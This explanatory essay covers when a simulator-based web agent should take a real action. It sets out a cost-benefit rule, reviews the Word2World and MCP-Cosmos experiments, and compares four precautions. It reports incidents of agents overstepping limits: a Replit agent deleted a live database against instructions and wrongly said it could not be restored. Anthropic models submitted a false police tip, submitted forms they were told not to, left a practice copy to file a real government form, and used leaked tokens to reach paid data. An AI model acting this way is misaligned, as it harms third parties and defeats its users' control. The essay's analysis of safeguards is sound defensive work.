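Suppose the ticket agent has imagined all five pages of a booking and has to choose a fare. It can choose now, or it can first take a real action, such as loading the site's pages, and choose afterwards. The decision depends on six quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| c | The action's ordinary cost in time and computation | 1 euro |
| q | The chance that the action does lasting harm | Depends on the action |
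| D | The size of that harm | 300 euros |
| p | The chance of a wrong final decision without the observation | 0.41 |
| p′ | The chance of a wrong final decision after the observation | 0.10 |
| L | The loss from a wrong final decision | 300 euros |

If the agent chooses now, its expected loss is pL. If it acts first, it pays c, risks an expected harm of qD, and still faces an expected loss of p′L. Acting first is better when c + qD + p′L is less than pL, which gives the rule

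c + qD < (p − p′)L

The left side is the cost of the observation and the right side is its benefit. For a simulator that predicts each page correctly 90% of the time, p is 0.41 when the agent has only imagined the five pages, and p′ is 0.10 when it has seen four real pages and has only the payment left to predict. These values pessimistically assume that any mistake leads to the wrong fare.

The observation is worth (0.41 − 0.10) × 300 = 93 euros. If visiting the pages carries a 1% risk of lasting harm, perhaps because a click might place an order, the visit costs 1 + 0.01 × 300 = 4 euros and is worthwhile. Even if each of the four pages cost that much, the total would be only 16 euros. Buying a ticket just to read the refund terms on its confirmation page costs 1 + 300 = 301 euros, so the agent shouldn't do it. The break-even value of q, the risk of lasting harm, is (93 − 1)/300, or about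 0.31.

Even a test purchase that removed all doubt would fail the rule here, because its benefit would be only 0.41 × 300 = 123 euros. The answer changes if the agent can cancel the purchase for a small fee. With a fee of 20 euros, D is 20 and the test costs 21 euros.

The rule compares only two choices, but the agent can often hand the task back to the user instead. Suppose this costs the user 40 euros' worth of time and trouble. That is less than the 123 euros the agent expects to lose by choosing now, so it should measure the observation's value against a loss of 40 euros. After seeing the pages, it expects to lose 30 euros, so the observation is worth only 10. The 4-euro visit is still worthwhile, but the break-even risk of lasting harm falls from 31% to 3%.

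One observation can also help with later bookings. If the simulator would otherwise repeat its mistakes, an observation that corrects them for four bookings is worth 372 euros, more than the test purchase costs. Exploration in reinforcement learning is worthwhile for the same reason. On a live ticket site, though, the first user would pay 300 euros for information that mostly helps other people.

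### When the simulator also predicts the harm

The rule needs a value for q, and the simulator may be the agent's only source for it. Suppose the passenger form ends with a "Continue" button. The simulator predicts that the button opens a summary page, with a 1% risk of lasting harm. In fact, the site has the user's card on file and charges it immediately. The agent calculates a cost of 4 euros for an action that costs 301. The calculation doesn't reveal the error, because the risk estimate relies on the same wrong prediction as the page description.

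Searching for an informative action makes this more likely. Suppose the agent considers ten buttons that would each place an order, and the simulator wrongly describes each one as harmless with an independent probability of 0.1. At least one of them will look harmless 65% of the time. The agent might still pick a button that really is harmless, but placing an order leads to the confirmation page, which contains the refund terms the agent wants to see. An order that looks harmless therefore also looks like the most useful test available, and the agent selects it because the simulator is wrong about its safety.

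Errors in p can make the agent skip a safe observation. If the simulator reports an inflated accuracy of 99% per page, the agent will estimate p as 0.05 and p′ as 0.01, and value visiting the four real pages at about 12 euros. If visiting them costs 16 euros, the agent will buy the ticket based only on simulated pages, with a true error risk of 41%.

A cautious agent can add a margin to q, much as Zhu and colleagues subtract an error bound before they accept a simulator's recommendation. Suppose earlier comparisons with real outcomes suggest that up to 10% of the actions the simulator rates as harmless are harmful. The agent then uses 0.11 instead of 0.01, which raises the cost of the page visit to 34 euros, still less than 93. If the possible harm were 3,000 euros, the visit would cost 31 euros with the original estimate and 331 with the cautious one, so the margin would change the agent's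 choice.

Developers have few real outcomes from which to estimate such a margin, because they try not to cause harm. For payments and deletions, a fixed rule is safer. The developer can treat every one as harmful, whatever the simulator predicts.

### Simulating the checkout in Word2World

Li and colleagues tested a way to reduce wrong decisions without taking any real action. In WebShop, the checkout ends the task, so an agent can't correct a wrong purchase. Before checking out, the agent simulated the purchase with the trained simulator, which predicted whether it would complete the task. If the prediction was success, the agent bought the product. Otherwise it carried on shopping and could check another purchase later. The researchers allowed up to 2, 4, 10 or 50 checks per task and measured the success rate:

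| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 33.9% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1% | 23.6% | 23.6% | 23.1% | 25.1% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.8% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0% | 31.0% | 29.5% | 28.0% | 27.5% |
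| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| Average | 30.2% | 34.7% | 34.3% | 34.3% | 33.7% |

All seven agents did better with the check at every limit tested, so it probably helped. With up to two checks, the average gain was 4.6 percentage points, nearly half of which came from GPT-4-turbo. The test set has only 200 tasks, so chance could explain most of the other agents' individual gains.

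Allowing more than two checks brought no further gain on average. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's history and therefore its behaviour, which makes the predictions less reliable. Another possible reason is that each further check gives the simulator another chance to approve a wrong product. Li and colleagues recommend allowing between 2 and 10 checks.

WebShop's success rate also counts a wrong purchase and no purchase equally as failures, but on the ticket site a wrong purchase costs 300 euros, while no purchase only wastes some time. An agent that never bought anything would score zero even though it avoided every bad purchase. To judge the check as a safeguard, a developer would need to know how many bad purchases it stopped and how many it approved, but the published results give only task success.

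### Planning every tool call in advance

Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026), in *MCP-Cosmos*, go further and simulate the whole plan before the agent takes any real action. Their agents use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools such as search engines and databases. The agent proposes a series of tool calls, and a simulator generates the response to each one. The agent then selects the best simulated plan and executes it with the real tools. The design allows the agent to revise the plan when a real call fails, but the researchers left this step out of their tests because of its expense.

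The experiments used 24 tasks from MCP-Bench, a benchmark of live tool services. Each task combined two or three services, such as an encyclopedia and a museum catalogue. Some agents built a single plan, and others searched a tree of possible plans. The simulator was one of three models: GPT-OSS-120B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or a small model trained on tool environments. The comparison agent, ReAct, called the real tools step by step. In the table, task fulfilment is a language-model judge's score out of 100 for how much of the task the agent completed.

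| Planning model | Measure | ReAct, no simulator | Whole plan simulated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Successful tool calls | 77.7% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Real tool calls per task | 7.0 | 1.5–2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Task fulfilment | 46.8 | 31.4–38.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Successful tool calls | 83.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Real tool calls per task | 29.8 | 1.1–7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Task fulfilment | 66.6 | 41.6–51.0 |

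The agents that simulated first made far fewer real calls, but they completed less of each task. The perfect success rate may partly reflect record-keeping, because the published algorithm records a real call only if it succeeds. The size of the loss in task fulfilment is also uncertain, because the token counts imply that some versions covered only 8 to 11 of the 24 tasks.

ReAct probably did better because its agent could learn even from a failed call. When a search returned an error, the agent could read the message and try different terms, whereas the other agents had to continue with a plan based on imagined responses. Looking up an encyclopedia article also does no lasting harm, so qD is close to zero and almost any informative call is worth making under the rule.

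Simulating first could be the better choice for tools that delete records or send money, where ReAct's trial and error would be dangerous. Ganapavarapu and Patel leave such tools to future work. With GPT-OSS-120B as the planner, simulating first used between 83,000 and 302,000 tokens per task, compared with 50,000 for ReAct.

### A deleted database and a false police tip

Agents outside these experiments have already taken harmful actions on real systems. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin reported that the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies, despite an instruction to make no further changes. The agent said that the platform could not restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it with the platform's rollback function.

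The deletion turned out to be reversible because the platform had kept an earlier version of the database. If Lemkin had believed the agent's mistaken claim that the data couldn't be recovered and given up, the harm could have become permanent. An agent's claim that an action can or cannot be undone is also a prediction, and in this case a person could test it safely by trying the rollback.

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described several cases in which its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip saying the sender remembered seeing someone who matched the description. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic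 Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions forbade purchases, logins and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general.

The site marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The agent had done nothing to limit the harm, and it did not control the spam filter. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. If the filter had let the tip through, investigators could have worked on it for more than two months before anyone corrected it. Lasting harm therefore depends partly on how soon someone notices the action.

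Another of Anthropic's cases is closer to the "Continue" button on the ticket site, because the model mistook an irreversible step for one it could go back from. In a separate test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission of a form, but it mistakenly submitted the form several times because it predicted another confirmation page, Search Engine Journal reports.

The published accounts of the Replit and Anthropic incidents don't describe any agent previewing its actions in a simulator, so they are not evidence for or against lookahead. Better predictions might have helped with the missing confirmation page. Anthropic attributes most of its cases to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task, as quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Better predictions would help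 less with persistence, because an agent that behaves this way may predict the result of its action correctly and take the action anyway.

### Four precautions

Developers can reduce the risk of a real action by having the agent try reversible actions first, giving it a test copy of the system, saving checkpoints, or asking a person to confirm. How well each precaution works depends on the action:

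| Precaution | Buying a ticket | Deleting a database | Submitting a police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible probe | Shows the price and refund terms | Shows which records the command would delete | Shows the form, but not what happens after submission |
| Test copy | Shows the whole booking, if the copy is up to date | Lets the agent run the command harmlessly | Keeps the tip from the police, if the agent stays in the copy |
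| Checkpoint | Can't recover the payment | Restores the data up to the last save | Can't withdraw the tip |
| Human confirmation | Catches a wrong fare, if the user reads the real terms | Stops the command, if the agent can't run it without approval | Stops the tip, if someone is present to review it |

An agent can begin with actions that gather information without changing anything, such as loading the site's refund policy. This also makes riskier tests less worthwhile. Once the chance of a wrong decision has fallen to 0.10, no further observation can be worth more than 30 euros, and the break-even risk falls from 31% to about 10%.

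If no harmless probe exists, the agent may be able to make the real change on a small scale. An agent that has to correct 1,000 customer records can change one, read the result, and continue only if the record is right. A wrong plan will then probably do some harm, but D is small.

Probes can't show whether the payment will go through, and allowing every read-only action can still let an agent do harm. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 found access tokens in a settings file that a local government's property map sends to every browser. It used them to query the map's server directly and obtained data otherwise available only for a fee, as Search Engine Journal reports.

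The agent can press the payment button on a test copy of the ticket site and read the confirmation page without spending anything. This carries almost no risk of lasting harm, and it lets the agent see the result of the final step, which it can't learn by probing the live site. After Lemkin's database was deleted, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the platform would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

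A copy is useful only as long as it matches the original. If it has last year's refund terms, the agent may buy the wrong fare with more confidence than it would have had without the copy. Keeping a copy of a large shared system up to date also takes a lot of resources, and Li, Inan and colleagues designed their read-only simulator partly to avoid needing such a copy.

The agent also has to stay inside the copy. In another Anthropic test, an unreleased model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. When the practice version failed to open, or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the real government website and submitted the real form. This happened several times in the same evaluation, according to Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue*. The developer therefore has to block access to the live site, as well as telling the agent to use the copy.

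Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its security and monitoring measures reliably catch such behaviour. This prevents false tips, but it also removes the real observations needed to check an agent's predictions against today's websites.

A checkpoint is a restorable saved version of a system. It reduces D to the resources needed to restore the system plus the value of any work added since the save. Tree search on self-hosted sites depends on these resets. In a system with checkpoints, the agent can try almost anything and compare the result with its prediction.

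Restoring a checkpoint undoes only the changes inside the system that was saved. Restoring a database doesn't recall emails the application has already sent, and restoring the agent's computer doesn't cancel a ticket it has booked. On a shared system, a restore also erases what other people have done since the checkpoint, such as placing orders. The checkpoint also needs protection, because an agent with permission to delete a database may have permission to delete its backups. Someone also has to notice the damage before newer checkpoints replace the last good one.

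**Human confirmation.** An agent can also use the rule to decide when to ask the user. Suppose the ticket agent has loaded the four real pages, so the chance of a wrong purchase is 10%, and the user values the attention a question takes at 5 euros. If the user catches two thirds of wrong choices, asking saves an average of 0.10 × 2/3 × 300 = 20 euros, which is more than 5, so the agent should ask before it pays. For an earlier click that would cost only 1 euro to reverse, the same question would save about 7 cents. Asking often also makes each question less useful, because people who have to approve every click tend to stop reading what they approve.

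Confirmation works only if the user sees real information. If the agent asks for approval of a "fare with free cancellation", but the cancellation terms came from the simulator and are wrong, the user is likely to approve the mistake. The request should therefore show the real page, including the price and terms.

The developer also has to enforce the confirmation outside the model. Lemkin's agent was told to make no changes, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before submitting, but both acted anyway. A stronger design withholds the card details or the permission to delete until the user approves. Software that looks for a "Pay" button could miss a payment made through a "Continue" button, but an agent without the card details can't pay through either one if the site has no card on file.

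Agents that run overnight or in large numbers may have nobody available to confirm their actions, but automatic monitors can block some of those actions. Anthropic tested its new safeguards on the cases it had reported, and they blocked every one, according to Search Engine Journal. The company already knew about those cases, so the test is weak evidence of how many new ones the safeguards would catch.
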